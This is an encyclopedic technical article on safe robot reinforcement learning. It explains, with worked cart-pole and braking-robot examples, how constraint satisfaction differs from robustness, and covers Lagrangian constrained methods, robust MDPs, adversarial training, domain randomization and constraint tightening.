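# Robustness and constraint satisfaction as separate components of safety in robot reinforcement learning

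## Safe robot learning and its two requirements

Safe robot learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning that studies how to keep robots from damaging themselves or their surroundings when their behaviour is partly learned from data. Much of the work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries out inputs, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more. On a physical robot, one error can break a motor or hurt someone. Training in a simulator avoids this risk, but the learned behaviour will then meet friction, payloads and sensor noise that the simulator modelled slightly inaccurately.

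Researchers usually require two things of a safe learning robot. The first is constraint satisfaction, which means keeping its states and inputs within set limits. The second is robustness, which means continuing to work when the robot or its surroundings differ from those in training. A robot can have one without the other, and the two have mostly separate mathematics, methods and tests, although papers often mention them together as if they were one property.

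### A cart, a pole and a track

The field's standard toy robot is the cart-pole, a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged on top. The hinge has no motor, so only pushes on the cart can keep the pole from falling. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a documentation page from a widely used collection of simulated tasks, traces the problem to Barto, Sutton and Anderson, early researchers in reinforcement learning.

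The robot's state consists of the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The input is the push. Gymnasium's version allows only a fixed push to the left or right, whereas a physical cart could apply any force up to its motor's force limit. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and input. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the measured state to the next input. The robot receives a reward of 1 for every time step until the run ends, and the sum of these rewards is the return. A run ends after 500 steps, or earlier if the pole leans by more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track.

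That early stop is a weak way to handle the track limit. Crossing the limit forfeits future reward, so a policy that maximises return will normally learn to avoid it. But the limit matters only through its effect on the return, so if a task rewarded crossing enough, the policy would learn to cross. Constraint satisfaction makes the limit a requirement separate from the reward.

The dynamics also depend on quantities that a designer may not know exactly. *package fehu*, an OCaml reimplementation, lists the same values as Gymnasium: a cart of mass 1.0, a pole of mass 0.1 and half-length 0.5, a push of 10 and a time step of 0.02. In metric units, that is a one-kilogram cart with a one-metre pole. Under the equations of motion, if nothing pushes the cart, a small lean of this pole grows by a factor of about 2.7 every quarter of a second. With a half-metre pole of the same mass, the same growth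 takes 0.18 seconds and the same push turns the pole twice as sharply, so a policy that suits the longer pole may over-correct the shorter one. A two-metre pole falls more slowly, but the cart has to travel further to get back underneath it, which uses up track.

If the designer assumes the pole is one metre long, the nominal dynamics are those of a cart-pole with a one-metre pole. If the real pole could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 metres long, the dynamics for all lengths in that range form an uncertainty set.

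### The problem statement and its three levels

Control engineers and machine-learning researchers long described this kind of problem in different vocabularies. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review written for both groups, proposed a common statement with three components: a model of the system, an objective and a set of constraints. The model is

$$x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k),$$

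where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the input and $w_k$ random noise. The objective adds up a number for each step and expresses the task. The review minimises it, as control engineers do. Reversing the sign gives the return that reinforcement learning maximises. Each constraint is a function $c^j$ that is zero or negative as long as the robot keeps limit $j$. For the cart-pole, one such function is the cart's distance from the centre minus 2.4, and another is the size of the push minus 10.

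Any of the three components may be wholly or partly unknown. The review therefore splits each true function into a nominal part, which holds the designer's prior knowledge, and an unknown part that the method has to learn from data. For the dynamics,

$$f_k = \bar f_k + \hat f_k .$$

On the cart-pole, $\bar f$ would be the equations for a one-metre pole, and $\hat f$ would be everything those equations get wrong. The limits can also be uncertain. For example, a fruit-picking gripper may start with no estimate of how hard it can squeeze before the fruit bruises. A learning method uses prior knowledge and data to produce a policy. That policy is judged against the best result achievable under the true functions, which the designer never fully knows.

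Brunke and colleagues then distinguish three levels at which a robot can satisfy its constraints. At Level III satisfaction is guaranteed:

$$c_k^j(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0 \quad \text{for every step } k \text{ and every constraint } j.$$

The cart never passes the 2.4 mark, whatever the noise does. Level II asks for satisfaction with a stated probability:

$$\Pr\big(c_k^j(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0\big) \ge p^j .$$

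Setting $p^j$ to 1 turns this into Level III. Smaller values can seem stricter than they are, because the formula applies the probability to each step, not to the whole run. At 0.99, if violations at different steps were independent, fewer than one run in a hundred would complete 500 steps without a violation. Violations on a real robot tend to cluster, so the true share of runs without violations would probably be higher, but $p^j$ alone does not determine it.

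At Level I the method merely encourages satisfaction. It can do so by relaxing the limit to

$$c_k^j(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le \epsilon_j$$

and adding a penalty to the objective that vanishes only when every $\epsilon_j$ is zero. It can also bound an expected total over the whole run of $N$ steps:

$$J_{c^j} = E\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c_k^j(x_k, u_k, w_k)\right] \le d_j .$$

The constrained Markov decision process, the usual framework for constraints in reinforcement learning, uses a discounted version of this bound. The bound limits the average cost over runs, so it can allow long violations in individual runs. If the constraint cost is 1 for each step the cart spends beyond its limit and the threshold $d_j$ is 25, a policy that exceeds the limit for 25 steps in every run meets the threshold. So does a policy that stays within the limit in nineteen runs out of twenty and spends all 500 steps of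 the twentieth beyond it, assuming the run is allowed to continue. A single robot often has constraints at different levels, typically hard limits on inputs and softer ones on states.

The levels describe how firmly a limit holds, but not the range of dynamics under which it holds. Each formula refers to states that the true dynamics produce, but a designer who has only the nominal model can check the formulas only for the nominal robot. Any claim about the real robot requires an additional statement of how far its dynamics might differ from the model.

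### Where the division comes from

Control theory has worked on that further statement for decades. Classical robust control starts from a linear nominal model and a known, bounded set that contains everything the model might have wrong:

$$x_{k+1} = (\bar A + \hat A)x_k + (\bar B + \hat B)u_k + w_k .$$

The matrices with bars are the engineer's model, the ones with hats are its errors, and $w_k$ is outside disturbance. The engineer designs one controller that keeps the system stable for every error and disturbance in the set, and leaves it unchanged afterwards. Stability means, roughly, that the state stays close to a desired state or returns to it. For the cart-pole, the desired state is the pole upright and the cart at the centre, and the controller has to be stable for every pole length in the set. Stability doesn't limit how far the cart travels on the way back, so a controller can be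 stable for every pole and still need three metres of track on a side that has only 2.4.

Newer versions that learn from data have the same gap. Brunke and colleagues describe methods that model the unknown dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error estimate to each prediction. As data come in, the estimated error shrinks and the controller can be less cautious. One team showed this on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The methods guarantee stability with a stated probability but don't account for limits on states or inputs.

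Robust model predictive control adds limits on the state and inputs. A model predictive controller plans a short sequence of inputs, applies the first, and plans again from the robot's new state. The robust version also guarantees that the state and inputs stay within their limits for every disturbance in the uncertainty set, commonly by planning with the nominal model and limits that the designer has tightened in advance. This already achieves robust constraint satisfaction, but a large uncertainty set forces tight limits, which make the controller cautious and the robot perform poorly at its task.

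Reinforcement learning research makes a similar distinction. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, defined the subject as learning to maximise return in problems where it is important to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints". These are two different aims. The survey also puts worst-case and constrained criteria in separate groups when classifying methods that change what a learner optimises. The other groups penalise risk, for instance through the variance of the return, or borrow measures from finance.

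The worst-case criterion chooses the policy whose return is highest when things go as badly as they can. García and Fernández illustrate it with an example from Heger, in which one policy has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ and another $310 + 2\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning prefers the first. But that policy's worst outcome is $44 + 2\gamma$, while the other earns $310 + 2\gamma$ every time, so the worst-case criterion gives up one point of expected return to protect 266. Here the danger lies in chance events within a known world. When the dynamics themselves are uncertain, the minimum runs over a set $P$ of possible dynamics,

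$$\max_{\pi} \min_{p \in P} E_{\pi,p}[R],$$

with $\pi$ the policy and $R$ the return. García and Fernández tie this version explicitly to robust control. The constrained criterion instead maximises the expected return over only those policies that meet stated conditions.

The 2015 survey also describes different problems with the two criteria. Worst-case learning can be harmfully pessimistic because it plans for disasters that may never occur. Constraints need a threshold that is neither too loose nor too strict, which is difficult to choose, and constraints on long-run averages do not prevent a fatal mistake in the short term. Many of the constraints in the survey are also very different from a track limit. Some require a minimum expected return and others a maximum variance, so they are effectively conditions on task performance. The survey therefore separated the two criteria, but the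 division did not yet correspond cleanly to the one between limits and changed dynamics.

Two years later, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) divided safety problems differently. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, they built a set of worlds on grids of at most ten by ten cells and scored each with a performance function hidden from the learner. They called a problem one of specification if the visible reward differed from the hidden score, and one of robustness if the two were identical and something else made the task hard. This rule places constraint satisfaction within robustness. Their robustness problems therefore include an island world, where a robot must reach a goal without touching water and a side signal gives its distance from the nearest water cell. They also include a lava world, where the bridge across a lake of lava moves by one cell between training and testing. *Reward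 Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits these environments, keeps the same grouping.

The experiments in the 2017 paper nevertheless support a finer division. Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. On the island, where the layout and physics stayed the same, both learned to reach the goal but stepped into the water more than a hundred times while learning, because neither could use the distance signal. In the lava world, both failed once the bridge had moved. Rainbow averaged a return of −72.5 and A2C −78.5, in a task that gives 50 for reaching the goal and deducts 1 per step. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. The lava failure was visible in the return, but to show the failure on the island, Leike and colleagues had to plot the steps into water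 separately.

A third scheme, which Ortega and Maini proposed in 2018, sorts safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance, which covers understanding and controlling a system. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) illustrates the robustness category with a robot vacuum that breaks a vase, an object absent from its training data. The vase is unfamiliar, and breaking it violates a limit that any owner would want kept. Broad schemes for AI safety have little reason to separate these two problems, but a robot's designer does, because teaching the vacuum about more objects is a different job from limiting its contact force.

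The 2021 review by Brunke and colleagues separates the two requirements roughly as they are separated now. It presents constrained Markov decision processes as the way to satisfy constraints and robust Markov decision processes as the way to achieve robustness under different dynamics, and it surveys the methods for each separately. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also has separate chapters on robustness and safety, and uses "safety" to mean constraint satisfaction.

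### Reasons for dividing, and an untidy border

The simplest reason to treat robustness and constraint satisfaction separately is that they concern different unknowns. The pole's length is a property of the dynamics that a designer could in principle measure. The usable length of track depends on what the designer will accept, and the designer may know it to the millimetre while only guessing at the pole's length.

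Each requirement therefore needs different information from the designer. For constraint satisfaction, the designer must state the limits and how firmly they must hold: always, with some probability, or on average below a threshold. For robustness, the designer must specify a set of possible dynamics, such as those for all pole lengths between 0.8 and 1.2 metres. A carelessly chosen threshold permits violations even when the robot matches the nominal model. If the uncertainty set is too narrow, the guarantee may not cover the real robot, and if it is too wide, the robot behaves too cautiously.

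Robustness and constraint satisfaction can also fail separately, and fixing one failure does not necessarily affect the other. Suppose a policy trains on poles of many lengths, on a simulated track without ends, with a reward only for keeping the pole upright. It may balance all of them and still roll off a real track, since the reward never depended on the cart's position. Another policy may keep the cart within the limits over many runs with the one-metre pole, then drop a pole of 1.2 metres.

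The two requirements also need different tests, for the same reason. To measure constraint satisfaction, an experimenter counts violations, often during training as well as afterwards, and can leave the dynamics unchanged. To measure robustness, the experimenter must change the dynamics and check whether the robot's learned behavior still works. Among the platforms that Xu and colleagues list, the physics simulator MuJoCo is used to test robustness because it lets testers alter mass, friction and joint damping, while Safety Gym and similar suites include zones the robot must respect. The Dynamic Systems Lab, the research group behind the 2021 review, included constraint specifications and simulated disturbances as separate features in its benchmark safe-control-gym.

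Robustness and constraint satisfaction overlap on stability in the review by Brunke and colleagues. The review lists limits on states, limits on inputs, and guarantees of stability as three kinds of safety constraint. But stability under bounded disturbances is also what classical robust control provides, so the same property appears as a constraint in the problem statement and as a product of robustness in the account of control theory. As a result, the quadrotor methods that ignore all state and input limits still earn Level II in the review because they guarantee stability. A Level II rating therefore doesn't guarantee that a robot will stay within the edge of the track. It is clearer to reserve constraint satisfaction for limits on states and inputs, and to count stability under changed dynamics as robustness.

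Other authors think the two terms overlap enough to merge them. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) collected published definitions and found four meanings of "safe": consistent performance across conditions, respect for constraints, having the right objective, and accepting human intervention. They judged the first to be close to robustness and adopted one working definition for safe and robust learning together. Xu and colleagues cover the two properties in separate chapters but hypothesize that they are "not orthogonal". They cite work in which a policy that was safe without noise became unsafe when an adversary disturbed its observations.

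That is a good argument against treating the two as independent, though a weaker one for using a single word. Stating the observation about noise requires distinguishing between keeping a limit under nominal conditions and keeping it under disturbed ones. Methods that aim at both also tend to make the two parts explicit. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the robot learns a model of its own dynamics, draws a finite number of versions consistent with its uncertainty, and requires the constraints to hold jointly across all of them while it learns. On the cart-pole, this would mean drawing, say, twenty plausible pole lengths and accepting only plans that keep the cart on the track with every one. The track limit and the twenty pole lengths are separate inputs to this calculation, and a designer could get either wrong.

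## Constrained and robust decision processes, and why neither implies the other

A limit on the track and an unknown pole length enter reinforcement learning as two different extensions of one model, the Markov decision process. Its dynamics $P$ give the probability of every next state from the current state and input alone. A policy $\pi$ then has the expected return

$$J(\pi,P)=E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,u_t)\Big],$$

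with a discount $\gamma$ that is usually just below 1. Papers on constraints often leave $P$ out of the notation, since they consider only one version of the dynamics. Keeping it in makes the difference between the extensions easy to see: one adds a second sum next to $J$, and the other adds more versions of $P$.

A robot driving towards a wall illustrates both kinds of decision process. It approaches at 2 m/s, and on a floor with normal grip its brakes can slow it by at most 4 m/s². Braking steadily from speed $v$ at deceleration $a$ takes a distance of $v^2/2a$, so the robot needs at least 0.5 m to stop. The constraint is that the robot must not hit the wall, and the uncertain part of the dynamics is the floor's grip.

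### A limit on expected constraint cost

A constrained Markov decision process bounds $J_C(\pi,P)$, the expected total of the constraint-cost signal. For the robot at the wall, that signal could be 1 at the moment of a collision and 0 otherwise. The problem is

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi,\bar P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi,\bar P)\le d,$$

where $\bar P$ stands for the nominal dynamics and $d$ for the threshold. If $d$ is 0, the robot may never hit the wall. If $d$ is 0.01 and the discount is negligible, it may hit the wall in one run out of a hundred.

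An engineer who can specify the forbidden states may not need a learned cost. But *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points to hazards that are harder to specify, such as wear on a robot's components. No single state or input is forbidden in these cases, so the robot has to learn from the cost signal which behaviour raises it.

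### The Lagrangian method

Most constrained reinforcement learning solves this problem with a Lagrange multiplier, a device from classical optimisation. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, studied the approach for decision processes with expected total costs, which include discounted costs as a special case. It replaces the constrained problem with a single score,

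$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi,\bar P)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi,\bar P)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each unit of cost above the threshold. If a policy exceeds the threshold, the bracket is positive, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes the score arbitrarily low. If a policy stays within the threshold, the penalty can't lower its score below its return. The policy with the highest worst-case score over $\lambda$ is therefore the one with the highest return among policies within the threshold.

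Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy on $L$ while holding $\lambda$ fixed. The second measures the constraint cost of the new policy and adjusts the price. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page from an open-source library for safe reinforcement learning, gives the adjustment as

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d),\,0\big),$$

with $\eta$ a learning rate. The price rises while the policy violates the threshold, falls while the policy is below it, and never becomes negative.

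Suppose a warehouse robot has only two routes. The fast one earns a return of 10 and keeps the robot in a zone reserved for people for 40 steps. The slow one earns 6 and keeps it there for 10 steps. The threshold is 25 steps, and the learning rate is 0.001. Training starts with the penalty $\lambda$ at 0, so the robot takes the fast route, which scores 10 against 6. That route is 15 steps over the threshold, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.015 each round. After nine rounds, $\lambda$ is 0.135, and the fast route scores 7.975 against 8.025 for the slow one. The robot switches to the slow route, which is 15 steps under the threshold, so $\lambda$ falls to 0.12 and the fast route scores higher again. From then on, the robot alternates between the two routes.

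The cost averages exactly 25 over the alternation. The constrained problem has the same solution, a policy that chooses between the two routes by coin toss, with an expected cost of 25 and a return of 8. The Lagrange multiplier at which the two routes tie, 2/15, also gives a score of 8. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) explain this match in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. When policies can randomize in this way, the best multiplier recovers the full value of the constrained problem, provided at least one policy keeps its cost strictly below the threshold.

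A neural-network policy doesn't jump between two routes. It drifts, and the price lags behind it. While the cost is above the threshold the price keeps climbing, even if the cost has already started to fall, so the price peaks only as the cost crosses the threshold. By then it is too high, the policy becomes overcautious, and the cycle runs the other way. Stooke and colleagues recognised this as integral control, a feedback rule that responds to the running total of past errors and tends to swing when badly tuned. For a simplified problem in which parameters $x$ must satisfy $g(x)=0$, they start from an equation that Platt and Barr derived in 1988:

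$$\ddot x + A\dot x+\alpha\, g(x)\nabla g=0 .$$

This equation has the same form as the one for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls $x$ back towards the constraint, at a strength set by the learning rate $\alpha$, and the matrix $A$ supplies the friction. With too little friction, $x$ oscillates around the constraint. Stooke and colleagues added a term to the multiplier proportional to the current violation, which changes the friction to $A+\beta\nabla g\nabla g^{\top}$. The added matrix can never be negative, so it can only increase the damping. They also added a term that depends on how fast the violation is changing. On a simulated four-legged robot with a cost limit of 200, the cost oscillated throughout training under the ordinary update, while the new update damped the oscillations and kept the cost within the limit.

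However, *Saute RL* (2022) compared the same controller with an ordinary multiplier on other tasks and found no significant difference, even after considerable tuning. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) still describes the choice of multiplier as crucial and notes that there is little empirical evidence on adjusting it automatically. Users of OmniSafe know that a high initial multiplier or learning rate can leave the robot with a low return, while a low one can leave it violating the constraint. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the multiplier update with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It reports less oscillation, but so far only in simulation.

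Theory helps only partly during this phase. Convergence proofs have relied on adjusting the penalty weight more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues observe that this can produce many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), which applies the method to several learners under a shared constraint, calls the textbook update an idealised template. Practical algorithms estimate the cost from a sample of runs and may also change the objective or the optimiser.

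### What the threshold covers

The threshold still bounds only an average, as with the cart that spent one whole run in twenty beyond its limit. *Saute RL* measured the spread of costs on Car Goal, a simulated task in which a wheeled robot drives to a target past hazards. During training, the ordinary multiplier produced a mean constraint cost of 16.65 per run, but the cost reached 51 at the 90th percentile and 64 at the 99th. Stooke and colleagues' controller had a lower mean, 13.72, but a higher 99th percentile, 83. Saute RL's own method, which adds the remaining cost allowance to the robot's state, had a mean of 0.22 and a cost of zero at both percentiles, with a task return of 2.81 against 2.91. The task therefore did not make the long tail unavoidable, but a bound on the mean gives the learner little reason to remove it.

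Another response is to use a different Lagrange multiplier, or penalty weight, in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second neural network to set these weights, so that the penalty can be high in a dangerous state without making the robot overly cautious elsewhere. However, the network generalises from one state to its neighbours, which, according to the paper, amplifies the oscillations of the ordinary Lagrangian method.

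None of these refinements changes the $\bar P$ in the constraint. The bound applies only to runs under the nominal dynamics and does not limit $J_C(\pi,P)$ for any other $P$. Wang and colleagues give the example of a drone that uses more energy than expected because its real dynamics differ from those in training, so it runs out of battery and crashes. They conclude that ordinary constrained methods cannot guarantee that the constraint holds when the real dynamics deviate from the model.

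Maximising return makes this worse, because a policy can often get more return by using up the spare allowance under a threshold. If the robot gets more reward for stopping closer to the wall, the best policy at nominal grip leaves no gap. A designer can add a margin by hand, but a sensible size depends on how far the grip might fall, which the constrained problem doesn't specify.

### The worst case over a set of dynamics

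A robust Markov decision process has an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ of possible dynamics and no constraint cost. It ranks each policy by its worst-case return over that set, $\min_{P\in\mathcal P} J(\pi,P)$. Satia and Lave studied such problems as early as 1973. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the problem as a game in which the designer commits to a policy, and an adversary, sometimes called Nature, then picks the dynamics in $\mathcal P$ that give that policy its lowest return.

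The set of possible transition probabilities can be estimated from data. An engineer counts how often each next state followed each state and input, then includes every transition probability within some margin of the observed frequency, using a wider margin where there are fewer observations. If a set built this way contains the true dynamics with 95 per cent probability, the policy achieves at least its computed worst-case return with at least that probability. This guarantee applies to the return, so it accounts for collisions only to the extent that the reward penalises them.

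To solve an ordinary decision process, an algorithm computes a value $v(s)$ for each state, the best return obtainable from there. The values satisfy the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state is the reward for the best input plus the discounted value of whatever state follows. The robust version inserts a minimum:

$$v(s)=\max_{u}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,u}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,u,s')+\gamma v(s')\big],$$

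where $\mathcal P_{s,u}$ holds the possible distributions of the next state after input $u$ in state $s$. Suppose one input leads to a state worth 10 with a nominal probability of 0.8, which could be as low as 0.6, and otherwise to a state worth nothing. Another input leads for certain to a state worth 7. Leaving out immediate rewards and discounting, the ordinary equation values the inputs at 8 and 7 and selects the first. The robust equation values them at 6 and 7 and selects the second.

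An algorithm can start from any guess for $v$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, as in the ordinary case. With a discount of 0.9, the error falls below one per cent of its starting size within 44 passes. Each pass requires more computation than in the ordinary case because of the extra minimum.

### Rectangularity

The equation takes the minimum separately for each pair of state and input, which is valid only if the adversary's choice for one pair does not restrict its choice for any other. Researchers call an uncertainty set with this property rectangular, because each coordinate of a point in an upright rectangle can likewise take any value in its range, whatever the other coordinate is.

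Physical uncertainty is often not rectangular. If the robot's floor has a single unknown grip, that grip is the same one metre from the wall as at 30 centimetres, and the same for gentle braking as for hard braking. A rectangular set that covers this floor also contains floors whose grip changes from one centimetre to the next and with how hard the robot brakes. The worst case over this larger set is at least as bad, so a policy that does well there will also do well on the real floor, but it may guard against floors that don't exist.

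A small example from Grand-Clément's notes shows how much rectangularity can lower the worst-case return. From a starting state, one of two inputs leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth nothing. The learner then returns to the start and chooses again. An adversary decides at the outset which input is the good one, and the learner isn't told. At a discount of 0.9, the best policy without memory picks each input with equal probability and earns 2.37. A policy that remembers its first outcome picks correctly from then on and earns 4.29, whichever input is good. If the uncertainty set is made rectangular across states and inputs, it no longer links the outcomes of the two inputs. The adversary may then send both to the bad state, so every policy has a worst-case return of zero.

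A weaker version of rectangularity separates the states but lets the inputs within a state depend on each other. The equation must then be modified somewhat, and the best policy may have to choose between inputs at random. This weaker version would still not link the grip at two different distances from the wall.

Researchers accept these assumptions because the general problem is computationally hard. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) cites a recent proof that the two rectangular forms are essentially the only ones that allow this state-by-state calculation for every reward. A robot with one unknown parameter, such as grip, is easier to handle than the worst case,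 since an engineer could try fifty values of it. But a robot's states and inputs vary continuously, so no algorithm can list them all, and Brunke and colleagues warn that the restrictions needed to keep exact solutions tractable can limit those solutions to toy problems. Robot learning therefore relies mostly on two approximations.

### Adversarial training

The first approximation trains the adversary. Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning in 2017, and Brunke and colleagues describe it as a game between two learners with exactly opposed rewards, in which one learns to control the robot and the other learns to destabilise it. The two policies are trained alternately, each improving while the other stays fixed, so the robot's policy has to cope with stronger disturbances as the adversary finds them. The idea has roots in control theory, where an earlier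 method also trained a controller against a disturber. For linear systems, that method arrived at the same policy that engineers derive analytically in robust control.

Adversarial training can handle neural networks and continuous states, but it gives up the worst-case guarantee. The true worst case is the minimum return over every member of the uncertainty set. The return against a trained adversary can only equal or exceed that minimum, because the adversary applies the most damaging disturbance it has found so far, which may not be the worst in the set. If the adversary has learned badly, the robot's policy looks more robust than it is. The policy can also specialise in defeating the adversary it trained against. Vinitsky and colleagues addressed this in 2020 by training against a population of adversaries instead of one, which made the resulting policy harder for new adversaries to exploit.

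A separate problem is that even a perfect adversary does not show how a policy will handle disturbances larger than the adversary's designer allowed. Suppose the robot at the wall weighs 10 kg and the adversary can push it forwards with up to 5 N. The strongest push reduces the braking from 4 to 3.5 m/s² and increases the stopping distance to 0.57 m. A policy that has learned to start braking 0.57 m from the wall will stop in time whatever the adversary does. However, a floor with 20 per cent less grip has the same effect as a push of 8 N, and on that floor the policy hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

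### Domain randomization

Domain randomization needs no adversary. Before each simulated run, the trainer draws the uncertain quantities at random from chosen ranges, for example a mass, a friction coefficient and a motor strength, and the robot learns one policy for all of them. In place of the worst case, it maximises an average,

$$\max_{\pi}\ E_{P\sim\mathcal D}\big[J(\pi,P)\big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of the draws. Brunke and colleagues treat the ranges as a stand-in for the uncertainty set. They also name the main attraction, which is that any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do the training. In one project they cite, a quadrotor learned vision-based flight entirely in simulation, from scenes with randomised properties, and avoided collisions better in the real world as a result.

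The method also avoids the problem with rectangularity. One draw can set the floor's grip for a whole run, so the grip never changes in the middle of braking during training. A policy with memory can then infer from the first few steps which version of the dynamics applies, as in Grand-Clément's example.

Domain randomization maximizes average reward, so it does not protect against the worst case. Suppose the robot at the wall earns 10 points for stopping right at the wall, 8 for stopping 12.5 cm short, and none for hitting it. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the simulated floors have 20 per cent less grip, which raises the stopping distance from 0.5 m to 0.625 m. A policy that brakes 0.5 m from the wall earns 10 on normal floors and 0 on slippery ones, for an average of 9.5. A policy that brakes at 0.625 m earns 8 on normal floors and 10 on slippery ones, for an average of 8.1. Domain randomization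 therefore selects the later-braking policy, which hits the wall on every slippery floor. The worst-case criterion selects the earlier-braking policy, because its lowest reward is 8 rather than 0. With these rewards, braking early has the higher average only when more than one floor in six is slippery.

A trainer can shift the draws towards difficult cases, and Brunke and colleagues list several ways to do so. One uses Bayesian search to choose the ranges. Another trains a discriminator, a network that steers the simulator towards versions of the dynamics that the current policy has explored less. These strategies only change the weights in the average. As with the adversary's 5 N limit, training never covers values outside the ranges.

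### Two ways to hit the wall

The braking robot shows that either requirement can hold without the other. In a constrained decision process with a threshold of 0, nominal grip, and the points from the last example, the best policy drives at 2 m/s until the wall is exactly 0.5 m away, then brakes as hard as it can. The robot stops at the wall and earns 10 points. The expected constraint cost is 0, so the policy meets the strictest limit the problem can express.

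Then the grip falls by 20 per cent. The brakes now manage only 3.2 m/s², and the robot needs

$$\frac{2^2}{2\times 3.2}=0.625\ \text{m}.$$

The robot has 0.5 m to stop and hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. The expected constraint cost rises from 0 to 1 and the return falls from 10 to 0. A one per cent fall in grip would also have caused a collision, at a lower speed. Training had succeeded, since the policy was the exact solution to its constrained problem, but that problem included only the original level of grip.

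If the reward instead depends only on how quickly the robot reaches the wall, the best policy never brakes. From two metres away, at a top speed of 2 m/s, the robot arrives after one second whatever the grip, so the policy's return is the same on every floor. No policy arrives sooner, so this one exactly solves the robust problem for any set of grips. It also hits the wall at full speed in every run. Widening the uncertainty set would not change the best policy, because the return does not account for the collision.

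A designer can make a policy that meets one requirement also meet the other by building the second into the first. The points for stopping at the wall do this, because hitting it earns nothing. A policy robust to every grip down to 3.2 m/s² therefore brakes 0.625 m from the wall and keeps the limit across the whole set. This protection depends on the reward, and if a fast arrival earned more than a collision lost, the robust policy would go back to hitting the wall. It also covers only grips in the set, since braking at 3 m/s² takes 0.67 m, more than the 0.625 m available.

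The reverse construction draws the grip at random inside a constrained decision process, so the expected cost averages over floors as well as runs. With a threshold of 0, the robot may not hit the wall at any grip that has a real chance of being drawn. But with a threshold of 0.05 and slippery floors in 5 per cent of the draws, the robot that brakes late satisfies the constraint even though it collides every time on a slippery floor. Robust constrained decision processes therefore apply the threshold to each version of the dynamics separately.

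## Theory of constraints that hold under every plausible dynamics

Control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers combine robustness and constraint satisfaction in different ways. An engineer usually starts from a limit that must hold at every step and calculates how much margin to leave for model errors. A reinforcement learning researcher usually starts from a bound on expected constraint cost and requires it to hold under every dynamics model in an uncertainty set. The engineer's guarantee is stronger, but it requires a model whose errors have known bounds.

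### Tightening the limits

The robot driving towards the wall at 2 m/s is a simple example of the engineering method. With nominal grip it needs 0.5 m to stop. Suppose the engineer is confident that no floor will reduce the braking below 3 m/s². On the worst floor in this uncertainty set the robot needs 0.667 m, which is 0.167 m more than the nominal distance. The engineer can still plan with the nominal model if the plan treats the wall as 0.167 m closer than it is, a method called constraint tightening. The robot then starts to brake 0.667 m from the real wall and doesn't hit it on any floor in the set.

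Tightening the constraint reduces performance. If the robot always brakes as hard as it can, it stops 16.7 cm short of the wall on a normal floor. In the earlier scoring, stopping 12.5 cm short lost the robot 2 of the 10 points. If the points keep falling at that rate, the robot now scores about 7.3.

Feedback can recover much of this loss. A robot that measures its own deceleration can start braking 0.667 m from the wall and hold the deceleration at 3 m/s² on every floor, easing off the brakes where the grip is better. It then always stops exactly at the wall. On a normal floor it arrives 0.08 seconds later than a robot that brakes at the last moment.

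Tube-based model predictive control builds feedback of this kind into the plan. The controller plans a sequence of states $z_k$ and inputs $v_k$ as if there were no disturbance, and then applies

$$u_k = v_k + K(x_k - z_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the measured state and the matrix $K$ sets how strongly the robot steers back towards its plan. In a linear model, the error $e_k = x_k - z_k$ follows

$$e_{k+1} = (\bar A + \bar B K)\,e_k + w_k .$$

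If the feedback shrinks the error and the disturbance $w_k$ has a known bound, the engineer can calculate a set that the error never leaves. Placing this set around each planned state forms a tube that contains the robot's actual state. The planner must keep the whole tube within the limits.

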